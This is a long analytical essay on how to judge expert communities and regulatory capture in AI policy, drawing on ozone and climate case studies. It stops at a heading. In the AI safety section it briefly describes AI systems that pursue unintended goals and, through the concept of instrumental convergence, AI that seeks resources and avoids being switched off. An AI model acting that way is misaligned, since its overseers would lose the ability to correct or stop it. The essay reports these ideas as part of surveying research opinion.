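Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments, because only specialists can check much of what an expert says. But when two experts debate, a novice can still notice that one answers every point while the other never manages a reply. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of greater expertise. He warns against reading much into quick, smooth answers, which may only show that the expert was coached well.

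Counting how many experts hold a view is also risky. Goldman argued that ten followers who would repeat whatever their leader said add nothing to the leader's word. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that relying on such counts is often a bad idea, but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument. Anyone reading an open letter about AI should ask how many of the signatories formed their view separately. Track records are easier to use, since a forecast that only a specialist could assess today may be one anyone can check in three years.

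The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that citizens who can't assess the science can still assess the scientists, and can find out whether the trustworthy ones agree. Her criteria cover a person's training and research in the relevant field, signs of dishonesty such as misleading statements, and signs of irresponsibility such as dodging peer review or repeating a claim without answering its critics. She found that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily apply them to global warming. They are harder to apply to AI, where well-qualified people disagree and a lot of important work appears outside journals.

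Even a trustworthy expert can't settle what a government should do, because that also depends on what its citizens value. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., in *The Honest Broker* (2007), therefore separates two roles. An honest broker sets out a range of policies and what each would involve, while an issue advocate argues for one of them. Pielke thinks both roles are legitimate, but he objects to stealth advocacy, in which experts promote a policy while claiming only to report the science. A simple check is whether supporters of a rival policy would accept the adviser's description of that policy. Since Haas requires members of an epistemic community to share a policy aim, many of these communities will consist of issue advocates, and an official who wants an honest broker may have to appoint people from several of them.

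*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) provides criteria for judging advice as well as advisers. Useful advice has to be credible (technically sound), relevant to the decision, and legitimate, meaning that people with different values and interests can see that the process was fair to them. Improving one of these qualities often weakens another. For example, an international assessment of AI written by employees of frontier developers would probably be better informed, but many governments would trust it less.

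### Do AI safety researchers qualify?

AI safety researchers study how to stop advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Some are also safety advocates, while others never lobby. They easily pass the test of shared values, since the wish to prevent a catastrophe defines much of the field.

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces the founding ideas of AI safety to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the long-term future matters enormously) and the study of threats to humanity's survival. In its account, communities interested in these ideas merged and sustained themselves through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Their members then spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

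By Cross's measures this is a cohesive group. Ahmed and colleagues call it an epistemic community, though they are wary of how it fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. Their history of the group helps explain why its members started worrying early, but it can't show whether they were right to worry. It also describes less of the field than it used to. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, took up the subject after long careers in mainstream research, and about 30 countries have nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report that Bengio chairs.

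The field's central causal belief is roughly that a very capable AI system might pursue goals its developers didn't intend, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent this. Safety researchers disagree widely about how likely a disaster is, and so do AI researchers in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and received 2,778 responses in late 2023, a response rate of about 15%. Depending on how the question was worded, the median estimate of the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

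People who didn't answer the survey may have been more or less worried than those who did. The effects of wording are more troubling. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116. The two events are so similar that a gap of 69 years is hard to defend. The 2047 estimate was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before. Publishing papers on machine learning apparently doesn't make someone good at predicting where it will lead. The survey is strong evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond a fringe, but it is only weak evidence about the size of the risk. It is also three years old, so its results may be outdated given how quickly AI changes.

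In Haas's terms, these respondents are a profession, but a smaller survey suggests that they contain at least two camps. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such concepts. Safety advocates will conclude that the sceptics haven't studied the arguments, though sceptics could reply that people who find a theory implausible seldom learn its vocabulary.

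The field is weaker on shared standards of validity. Safety researchers run experiments on existing models, which other people can often repeat, but they also rely on forecasts and on informal reasoning about systems that nobody has built. They don't agree on how much the informal arguments should count. As for a shared policy aim, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That aim is too broad to rule much out, since the people who share it include some who want to halt the development of more powerful models and some who are building them.

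The withdrawal test has had at least one partial trial. Early writers on AI risk often stressed how hard it would be to specify human values for a machine. Large language models then turned out to be quite good at judging what people would approve of. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on the web forum LessWrong that this counted against the older arguments, and that their proponents hadn't acknowledged it. People from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the early writing came from, replied that they had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was to make it care about them. No belief was refuted if the early writers clearly drew that distinction, but otherwise the reply looks more like the trade association's new objection. People who have reread the texts still disagree, which is a good reason to write down in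 advance what would count as a refutation.

### Researchers who study present harms

Researchers who focus on discrimination, surveillance and corporate power also have a claim to be an epistemic community. They share a concern for people whom AI systems treat unfairly, and they tend to attribute the harm to skewed data and to the choices of the institutions that build and use the systems. Many want mandatory audits and limits on certain uses.

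Their best work is easier to check than most arguments about future AI. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the audit and reported that the companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The researchers published this result even though it weakened the original complaint against those companies, as members of an expert community should. Claims about corporate power are harder to measure, as Birhane and colleagues found when their two readers initially disagreed about most of the news articles.

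This group also faces a withdrawal test. Some of its members have argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Critics could still argue that officials and funders get distracted even if the public doesn't, but anyone who still makes the claim about the public should address this evidence.

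### One community, several or none?

AI researchers as a whole don't form an epistemic community, because they share methods but not a view of the dangers or a policy aim. Safety researchers and researchers on present harms are better described as two partly formed communities. Haas's scheme allows for this, and Cross expects rival communities to emerge from the same profession. Members of the two communities disagree about which harms deserve the most attention, but many in both want outsiders to be able to inspect powerful models.

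The narrower group of people who test models for dangerous abilities, inside and outside companies, may be the strongest candidate for a full epistemic community. They make a fairly specific causal claim, can often repeat each other's experiments, and broadly want testing before release. Secrecy about the most advanced models is probably their biggest handicap. It would be premature for a government to treat any of these groups as the voice of science on AI, or to dismiss one as a lobby because its members have strong values.

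### A checklist

No group will do well on every question below. How a group has responded to contrary evidence should count most, because that is hardest to fake.

| Question | Counts for an expert community | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Do members explain the problem in the same way? | Asked separately, they describe the same causes | They agree only on the policy they want |
| Did the policy aim come from the analysis? | Their early research led to the aim | The demand stays the same while the reasons change |
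| Have they said what would change their minds? | They published a prediction that could fail | They treat every outcome as confirmation |
| What did they do when evidence went against them? | They corrected the claim and revised or suspended their advice | They ignored the evidence or found a new argument for the same advice |
| Can outsiders check their work? | Rivals repeat the tests and get similar results | Only insiders can see the data or judge the methods |
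| Did supporters reach their view independently? | People with different training and employers came to it separately | Most of them are following a few leaders |
| Do they answer their critics? | They reply to the best objections in detail | They repeat the claim and attack the critics' motives |
| Are they open about advocacy? | They state their values and describe rival policies fairly | They present one policy as what the science requires |
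| Have they ever given advice that hurt their own side? | They reported findings that were awkward for their employer or allies | Their findings always suit their employer or allies |

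## Ozone: expert agreement and a converted industry

The dispute over the ozone layer is a good case for trying out the tests because scientists now know who was right. The layer, part of the stratosphere, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and electronics. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, supported the treaty and expected to profit from it. Many people who allege capture in AI policy would consider that enough evidence.

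### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, tell the story largely from DuPont's side. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere, but he assumed they were harmless. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

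DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity. Together with other firms, it put $3–5 million into academic research on the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, and it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont* points out that the company made this promise in a newspaper advertisement on 30 June 1975, and that by 16 July a trade magazine had quoted its chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish".

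Consumer brands began dropping CFCs before regulators acted. Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays in 1975, others followed, and the United States then banned most CFC aerosols. European governments didn't copy the ban, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. This left them with too many factories, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade.

The scientific case for regulation then weakened. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone, and in 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed controls on uses other than aerosols. But in 1982 and 1983 the Academy cut its estimate to 2–4%. Its scientists published the lower figures even though doing so undermined the case for regulation, as Haas would expect an expert community to do. DuPont saw no market for more expensive substitutes and stopped paying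 for research on them.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss, and researchers disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused it. In 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled the effects of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice that production shouldn't grow, and that September DuPont publicly supported international limits.

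Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. It required developed countries to halve their CFC production by 2000. The EPA and environmental groups had wanted to eliminate CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30.

### The phase-out

Almost immediately after the signing, research aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, which was strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost 1.7–3% of its ozone, and up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

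In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. They later brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. The Protocol helped by allowing governments to speed up an existing schedule by "adjustment", which doesn't need ratification. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* calls the original limits woefully inadequate and credits this procedure with much of the later progress.

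### Scientists, profits or precaution?

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews, gives most of the credit to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers. They collected the evidence, took it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, lists Molina and Rowland as members, along with Richard Benedick and John Negroponte of the US State Department. Some members of the community were therefore already inside the American government, running its negotiations.

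Haas writes that the community's methods included the "capture of various decision-making channels". He seems to mean only that its members obtained important posts. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is regulatory capture only if the members then used those posts to move policy away from the public interest.

Haas's account explains why the United States pushed for a treaty and why DuPont took the science seriously. It explains the European producers less well, since they had access to the same research. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that the French firm Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. James Sebenius, writing in *Knowledge, Power, and International Policy Coordination*, the journal issue that Haas edited, criticizes the epistemic community approach for having practically no theory of bargaining. He describes such a community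 as a coalition of "believers" that wants to grow until it can win.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on money. CFCs were barely profitable by the 1980s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and it expected few rivals to be able to make them. No customer would pay that much while CFCs were still on sale, so the new market depended on governments to restrict CFCs. A DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but the company had already chosen its direction in 1986. Years later, another DuPont manager said in the MIT Sloan Management Review article *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

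This helps to explain why the Americans moved first, since they had already lost the aerosol business that European firms still had. But substitutes would have cost more in the 1970s too. Falkner reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on them in the second half of that decade, then shelved the work. The difference by 1986 was the threat of regulation, which came from scientists, environmental groups and the ozone hole. The prospect of profit explains which side DuPont took once new rules looked likely, but not why they looked likely. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary.

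The profits were also less certain than they look in hindsight. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. Congress imposed a windfall tax on CFCs. It also limited HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone. DuPont had hoped HCFCs would meet up to 40% of future demand.

Karen Litfin's *Ozone discourses* (1994) offers a third account, in which "knowledge brokers" translated the science for politicians. Litfin argues that the brokers' framing of the evidence and their case for precaution influenced politicians before the science was settled. They encouraged politicians to think in terms of generations and not just the next few years. The India Environment Portal's review of the book, *Science backs the politically correct*, concludes that the epistemic community approach gives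 only a partial picture.

The dates support Litfin, because governments signed the treaty before the aircraft results had settled what was causing the hole. The disagreement between the EPA and DuPont in 1986 supports Litfin too. The EPA asked what it would take to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, and found that it would take an immediate 85% cut in emissions. DuPont asked whether current emissions posed an imminent hazard, decided that they didn't, and proposed a freeze. Even if they had agreed on the science, they could have differed, because the choice between those questions depends on how much risk people will accept.

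Others have made the same point about timing. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a legal petition with forcing the EPA to draw up a plan long before the science was certain, although the lawyer who wrote the petition also advised on the paper. Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, criticises a guide for American judges because it presents ozone policy as simply following from the science.

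However, the argument for precaution had already been made by 1983, without success. It succeeded only after the ozone hole made the danger vivid and substitutes made a ban affordable. A persuasive framing can also be wrong, and it took later measurements to show that this one was right. The three accounts fit together fairly well. Scientists and campaigners made regulation likely, the argument for precaution got a treaty signed before there was proof, and money made it easier for the largest producer to agree.

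### Company experts on the Protocol's panels

To tighten the treaty, governments had to know which uses of CFCs could switch to substitutes, and how soon. The affected companies held much of that knowledge, an advantage Falkner calls "technological power". Governments never seriously considered looking for substitutes themselves, so the companies' research strongly influenced what officials thought was feasible. This was a problem because chemical firms preferred substitutes that would work in existing equipment. They rushed to expand production of one, HCFC-22, even though scientists were warning by 1988 that it might soon be unacceptable.

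The Protocol has three expert panels, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*. One assesses the atmosphere, another assesses the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) assesses substitutes and their costs. TEAP has about 20 members, who serve as volunteers, and five committees that specialise in uses such as refrigeration. Some of these experts work for companies with a stake in the answer. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* tries to manage this with the following rules, among others:

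- Governments nominate the panel's members, but members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government, a company or a campaign group.
- Every year they must disclose any jobs, shares, patents or research grants that bear on the work, and who is paying for them to take part.
- Members may keep a commercial secret, but they must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on that topic.
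- A strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict of interest.
- If a conflict can't be resolved by discussion, three-quarters of the panel can vote to recuse a member from part of the work. The recused member may still answer questions.
- The panel doesn't recommend policy, and its reports have to reflect minority views.

Letting recused members answer questions is sensible, because the panel keeps their knowledge without giving them a say in the decision. The rules on openness are less impressive. Observers can't attend meetings and outsiders can't see drafts, so the public has to trust that members follow the rules.

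Governments tightened the treaty several times after the panels started work, so the company experts evidently didn't prevent this. The current conflict-of-interest rules can't be the reason, because governments adopted them only in 2012, long after the developed countries' deadline for ending CFC use.

A likelier explanation is that the companies wanted different things. The British producer ICI moved more decisively than DuPont into HFCs, which contain no chlorine, so it had less reason to defend HCFCs. Electronics firms had shown that they could manage without either HFCs or HCFCs. An official who heard from ICI, DuPont and the electronics firms would have been hard to mislead about what was possible.

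### Methyl bromide

The panels had a much harder time with methyl bromide, a pesticide used heavily by strawberry and tomato growers. Governments added it to the Protocol in 1992. Developed countries were supposed to phase it out by 2005, but they could ask for "critical use" exemptions where farmers had no feasible alternative. One of TEAP's committees reviews these requests, then all the governments decide.

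The requests for 2005 were so large that governments couldn't agree on them at their 2003 meeting and had to hold an extra one. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004), they exempted 13,256 tonnes for 11 countries. New supply for the United States could reach 7,659 tonnes, more than for the other ten countries combined. PANNA, which campaigns against pesticides, cites EPA data showing that Americans used 7,674 tonnes in 2002. American growers could therefore get almost as much new methyl bromide after the official deadline as they had used three years before it.

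When the committee couldn't verify what a government told it, it gave the government the "benefit of the doubt". This left room for information capture, since the people best placed to say whether an alternative was too expensive were often those asking for the exemption. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin also describes a confusing episode in which the California Strawberry Commission asked to change its exemption. The committee first suggested that governments make the change, but after European objections it said it had been misunderstood.

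Governments responded by ordering a review of how the committee worked, including its conflict-of-interest forms, how long members served and whether enough of them had experience with alternatives. At the next meeting, in Prague, American officials called the panel's conclusions "arbitrary". David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told PANNA that the committee had done well in "standing its ground". Governments accepted its recommendations but agreed to consider larger exemptions for 2006.

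The requests did shrink. The US government notice *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* put the request for 2010 at 15.7% of the country's 1991 level. But a few countries were slow to finish, and TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) shows that the committee was still reviewing nominations in May 2024.

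Gareau (2015), in *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide*, sees the delay as a warning of what happens when governments and companies can put profit and politics ahead of precaution. The delay is a better candidate for capture than anything DuPont did about CFCs. The baseline is that nobody should get an exemption if a workable alternative exists. If growers had such alternatives and persuaded officials to pretend otherwise, this was weak capture, because the treaty still did far more good than harm.

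Nobody has quite shown that, however. The growers' costs may have been real. Their requests may have fallen because they got the better alternatives they had said they would need, or because the early requests were inflated. Independent field trials on the farms in question would have been the best way to find out.

### Why DuPont's profits prove so little

Carpenter and Moss require that capture move policy away from the public interest, and the charge against DuPont fails that test. A reasonable baseline for the public interest is that chlorine in the stratosphere should stop rising and then fall, at a cost smaller than the harm avoided. DuPont lobbied, the rules changed and DuPont expected to gain, but the treaty and each tightening of the CFC schedule brought policy closer to that baseline. Atmospheric chlorine from these chemicals is now falling. If DuPont had got exactly what it asked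 for in 1986, policy would have ended up further from the baseline.

Some details are more open to question. DuPont liked the 1987 treaty partly because the alternative was a stricter American law. At the London meeting, the producers also escaped a requirement to license their new technology to developing countries. Someone could make a separate charge of capture about either one, with its own baseline, and the treaty's overall success wouldn't disprove it.

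Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between DuPont and the environmentalists one of "the green and the greedy", much like Bruce Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers". An official in 1986 had good reason to be suspicious when DuPont, the biggest CFC producer, asked for limits on CFCs. By 1988 those suspicions had little bearing on whether CFCs should be eliminated, because the crucial measurements came from British scientists in Antarctica and American research aircraft and did not depend on who stood to profit.

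Private gain is therefore weak evidence of capture when independent measurements support the rule. It is stronger evidence on questions that the measurements don't settle, such as how long to allow HCFCs. A government that dislikes the profits can tax them and keep the rule, as Congress did.

### What AI lacks

AI has no equivalent of ozone concentration. Scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's permission, and that one quantity covered most of what worried governments. The harms people fear from AI range from discrimination to human extinction, and no single number measures them all. The nearest equivalent is a test of whether a model can do a specific dangerous task. Outsiders often need the developer's help to run such tests, the results may be outdated once a new model appears, and the tests measure ability rather than actual harm.

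An official who hears a frontier developer ask for strict licensing is in the position of the official in 1986, not 1988. The developer might be right, or might want to keep out competitors, and there may be no measurement that makes its motives irrelevant. The official can reasonably give more weight to the developer's private gain, though that gain still can't prove capture.

The ozone scientists also made large mistakes, including failing to predict the hole. Because they were predicting something measurable, other people could find the mistakes within a few years. Safety advocates can fairly cite the Montreal Protocol as a case where governments were right to act before they had proof. But the negotiators in 1987 had evidence of a chemical mechanism that scientists could study in the laboratory and a hole they could measure, and there is not yet comparable evidence for the worst AI risks.

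The economics also differ. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and the companies that gave them up could sell substitutes. A developer that had to stop building more powerful models would have no obvious substitute to sell, so governments shouldn't count on an AI company having DuPont's reasons to change sides.

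## Climate: an assessed science and an organised opposition

Unlike DuPont, oil and coal companies had no profitable substitute for their main product, and many spent decades fighting limits on greenhouse gases. Some of their allies accused climate scientists of being the real interest group, dependent on grants and public alarm. Private documents from both sides have since become public, so outsiders can check what each side believed while it was trying to persuade governments.

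The scientists' main channel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. It assesses published research and does none of its own. Every five to eight years, hundreds of unpaid authors review the work on the physics of the climate, the effects of warming and the ways to limit it.

### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors for IPCC reports, and a bureau elected by governments chooses among them. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), the bureau must aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of new and experienced authors, and normally two or more authors from developing countries. This makes it difficult for one school of thought, or a few rich countries, to control a chapter, but it also means the bureau doesn't always choose the best-qualified person.

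The draft then goes through two rounds of review, the first by outside experts and the second by experts and governments. Review editors check that the authors deal with the comments, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the replies. A critic who thinks the authors ignored an objection can look up how they responded. The process takes a huge amount of work. The 2021 report on physical science attracted about 78,000 comments. Mistakes still get through. As PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) recounts, the 2007 report falsely claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Reviewers had queried the passage before publication.

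Authors also have to use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, so that confident and cautious writers describe the same evidence in the same words.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. Fixed terms let readers follow how a judgement changes over time. The IPCC judged it likely in 2001, and very likely in 2007, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. But the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that ordinary readers interpret the likelihood terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they take "very likely" to mean something much weaker.

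### Line-by-line approval

A full assessment runs to thousands of pages, and most officials read only the Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates approve that summary line by line, consulting the authors to make sure it agrees with the chapters. The chapters get a lighter endorsement and carry the label "not approved in detail".

Approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later, since its own delegates accepted every sentence. The UN's AI panel lacks this advantage because governments don't approve its reports. But the IPCC works by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a sentence that nearly everyone else accepts. In Berlin in 2014, some governments feared that figures sorting countries' emissions by income group would affect their obligations under the next climate treaty. Delegates cut the figures from the summary, but they stayed in the full report.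 Governments can therefore drop an inconvenient finding from the summary, but inserting a false one would be much harder.

The rules also let authors change a chapter to match the approved summary, as long as they list the changes in writing. In 1996, an industry group called the Global Climate Coalition accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" because the climate scientist Ben Santer had revised a chapter after a meeting with governments in Madrid. Santer replied that the changes answered review comments and that the IPCC's rules called for them. The historian Paul Edwards and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later agreed that Santer had followed the rules, though they found the rules vague. Schneider had worked on IPCC reports himself, so he was not a neutral judge.

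The IPCC works by consensus, and governments have failed six times in nearly three years to agree on when its next reports should appear. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, explains that some want all three main reports in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others object that this would rush the authors and politicise the science. The dispute then spread to the budget. At an online meeting in early December 2026, governments agreed on only part of the money for 2027 and put off the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. A government that wants the science to have less effect can delay the reports without tampering with any finding.

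### The Global Climate Coalition

Companies and trade associations from the oil, coal, car and electricity industries formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. It lobbied against binding limits on emissions and told politicians and journalists that the science was too uncertain to justify such limits.

The coalition's own technical advisers were less doubtful. Andrew Revkin reported in the *New York Times* in 2009 that they had called the basic science of the greenhouse effect "well established" in a 1995 draft. They also found the main contrarian theories unconvincing, but the coalition left that part out of the version it circulated. William O'Keefe, a former leader of the coalition, told Revkin that its leadership hadn't known of any gap between the advisers' views and the public campaign. The advisers did consider the size of future warming uncertain, so the coalition could honestly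 have argued about that.

The obvious test of whether the coalition captured American policy is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries and that the United States never ratified. In 2001 State Department staff wrote, in notes for an official about to meet the coalition, that President Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part based on input from you". This is unusually direct evidence of influence, although the line may have been flattery. But the Senate had voted 95–0 in 1997 against any treaty that set no limits for developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and trade unions had opposed Kyoto too. The coalition plausibly contributed to the rejection, but the United States might well have stayed out anyway.

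BP left the coalition in 1997, Shell and Ford later followed, and the coalition closed in 2002. According to Revkin, its budget in 1997, when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, was only $1.68 million.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

The best evidence about what a company privately knew comes from Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the company's old forecasts with the temperatures that followed. The study covers 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications, 12 of which contain a total of 16 warming projections, dating from 1977 to 2003.

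They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the predicted and observed trends was within the margin of error. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the measure. They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and anything below zero is worse than assuming no warming. The average score was 67%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the same measure of temperature over time.

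Exxon's public statements were different. According to a 1988 memo, the company's approach was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody understood the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, told an audience that we don't really know how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, though a 1982 Exxon projection had put the difference at 1.3°C.

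Emphasising uncertainty isn't necessarily dishonest, because every forecast has some. But Exxon's scientists had estimated the uncertainty in their forecasts at about 21%, close to independent researchers' 16% and small enough to rule out the possibility that humans were causing no warming. The company still told the public for years that scientists couldn't yet separate human influence from natural variation.

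Two of the researchers have given expert help to people suing oil companies, and both have supported campaigns to sell oil shares. Supran and colleagues also received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has campaigned against ExxonMobil. These ties are a reason for caution, but they matter less than they would for a study based on private data, since anyone can download the documents and temperature records and repeat the calculations. A stronger objection is that researchers can test only the documents that have become public, which may not be typical, although ExxonMobil could release others.

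The company can also rightly say that it didn't keep its science secret, because its researchers published five of the 12 documents in the scientific literature. This narrows the charge against it. Exxon's scientists mostly behaved as members of an expert community should, but its executives and advertisements then contradicted them in front of a much larger audience.

### Counting money and lobbyists

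Other researchers have tried to measure the opposition by its funding. In *Institutionalizing delay* (2014), the sociologist Robert Brulle identified 118 American organisations that opposed action on climate change and found financial records for 91 of them. Those 91 had a combined income that averaged just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Many were general think tanks that also worked on taxes, health care and foreign policy, and Brulle couldn't tell how much of their income went on climate. Several newspapers wrongly reported the whole amount as spending on climate change denial.

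Brulle's *The climate lobby* (2018) used the reports that lobbyists must file with Congress to estimate that organisations spent over $2 billion lobbying on climate between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. Fossil fuel companies, electricity companies and transport firms spent far more than environmental groups and renewable energy firms. But the total includes spending by companies that supported a climate bill, or that wanted one to pass with better terms for themselves, and it leaves out advertising and campaign donations.

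Environmental groups have money too. Matthew Nisbet's *Climate Shift* (2011) estimated that the big American groups took in more in 2009 than their opponents, though critics disputed how he compared them. The Global Climate Coalition had a good deal of influence on a very small budget. Spending shows who is trying to change policy and how hard, but it doesn't reliably show who succeeds.

Campaigners also count the fossil fuel lobbyists at the UN's annual climate conferences, or COPs. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, searched the lists of participants and found 2,456 at COP28 in Dubai in 2023. It found 1,773 at COP29 in Baku, according to Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*, and The Wire gives 1,602 for COP30 in Belém. Because attendance also fell, the lobbyists' share of participants in Belém, one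 in 25, was the largest so far.

The latest count uses a different method, so it is not comparable with those totals. For COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) lists 103 companies and industry associations that the think tank InfluenceMap had scored as obstructing climate policy or badly out of line with it. Sixty were fossil fuel groups, and the others included HSBC and Amazon. Together, the 103 sent about 500 people. Most attended on spare badges from governments or as guests of non-governmental organisations, but 31 sat on countries' official negotiating teams.

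The new method is better in one way, because it selects groups by what they have lobbied for and not just by industry. But it depends on InfluenceMap's view of what good climate policy is. The counts also depend heavily on definitions. *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026) mentions a separate count that found 50 fossil fuel representatives on Italy's delegation alone. At COP30 the International Chamber of Commerce objected that only three of the 148 people counted against it came from fossil fuel companies (e-mc2.gr, *Fossil fuel lobbyists outnumber all Cop30 delegations except Brazil, report says*, 2025). The counts can also be too low, because nearly one in six participants at COP29 didn't disclose an affiliation, according to Transparency International's *Fossil fuel interests are undermining UN climate negotiations*.

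Even a perfect count of lobbyists would measure access, not influence. The Dubai conference had the most lobbyists, and it was also the first at which governments agreed to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. They might have agreed on something stronger without the lobbyists, but a headcount can't show whether they would have.

### Are climate scientists an interest group?

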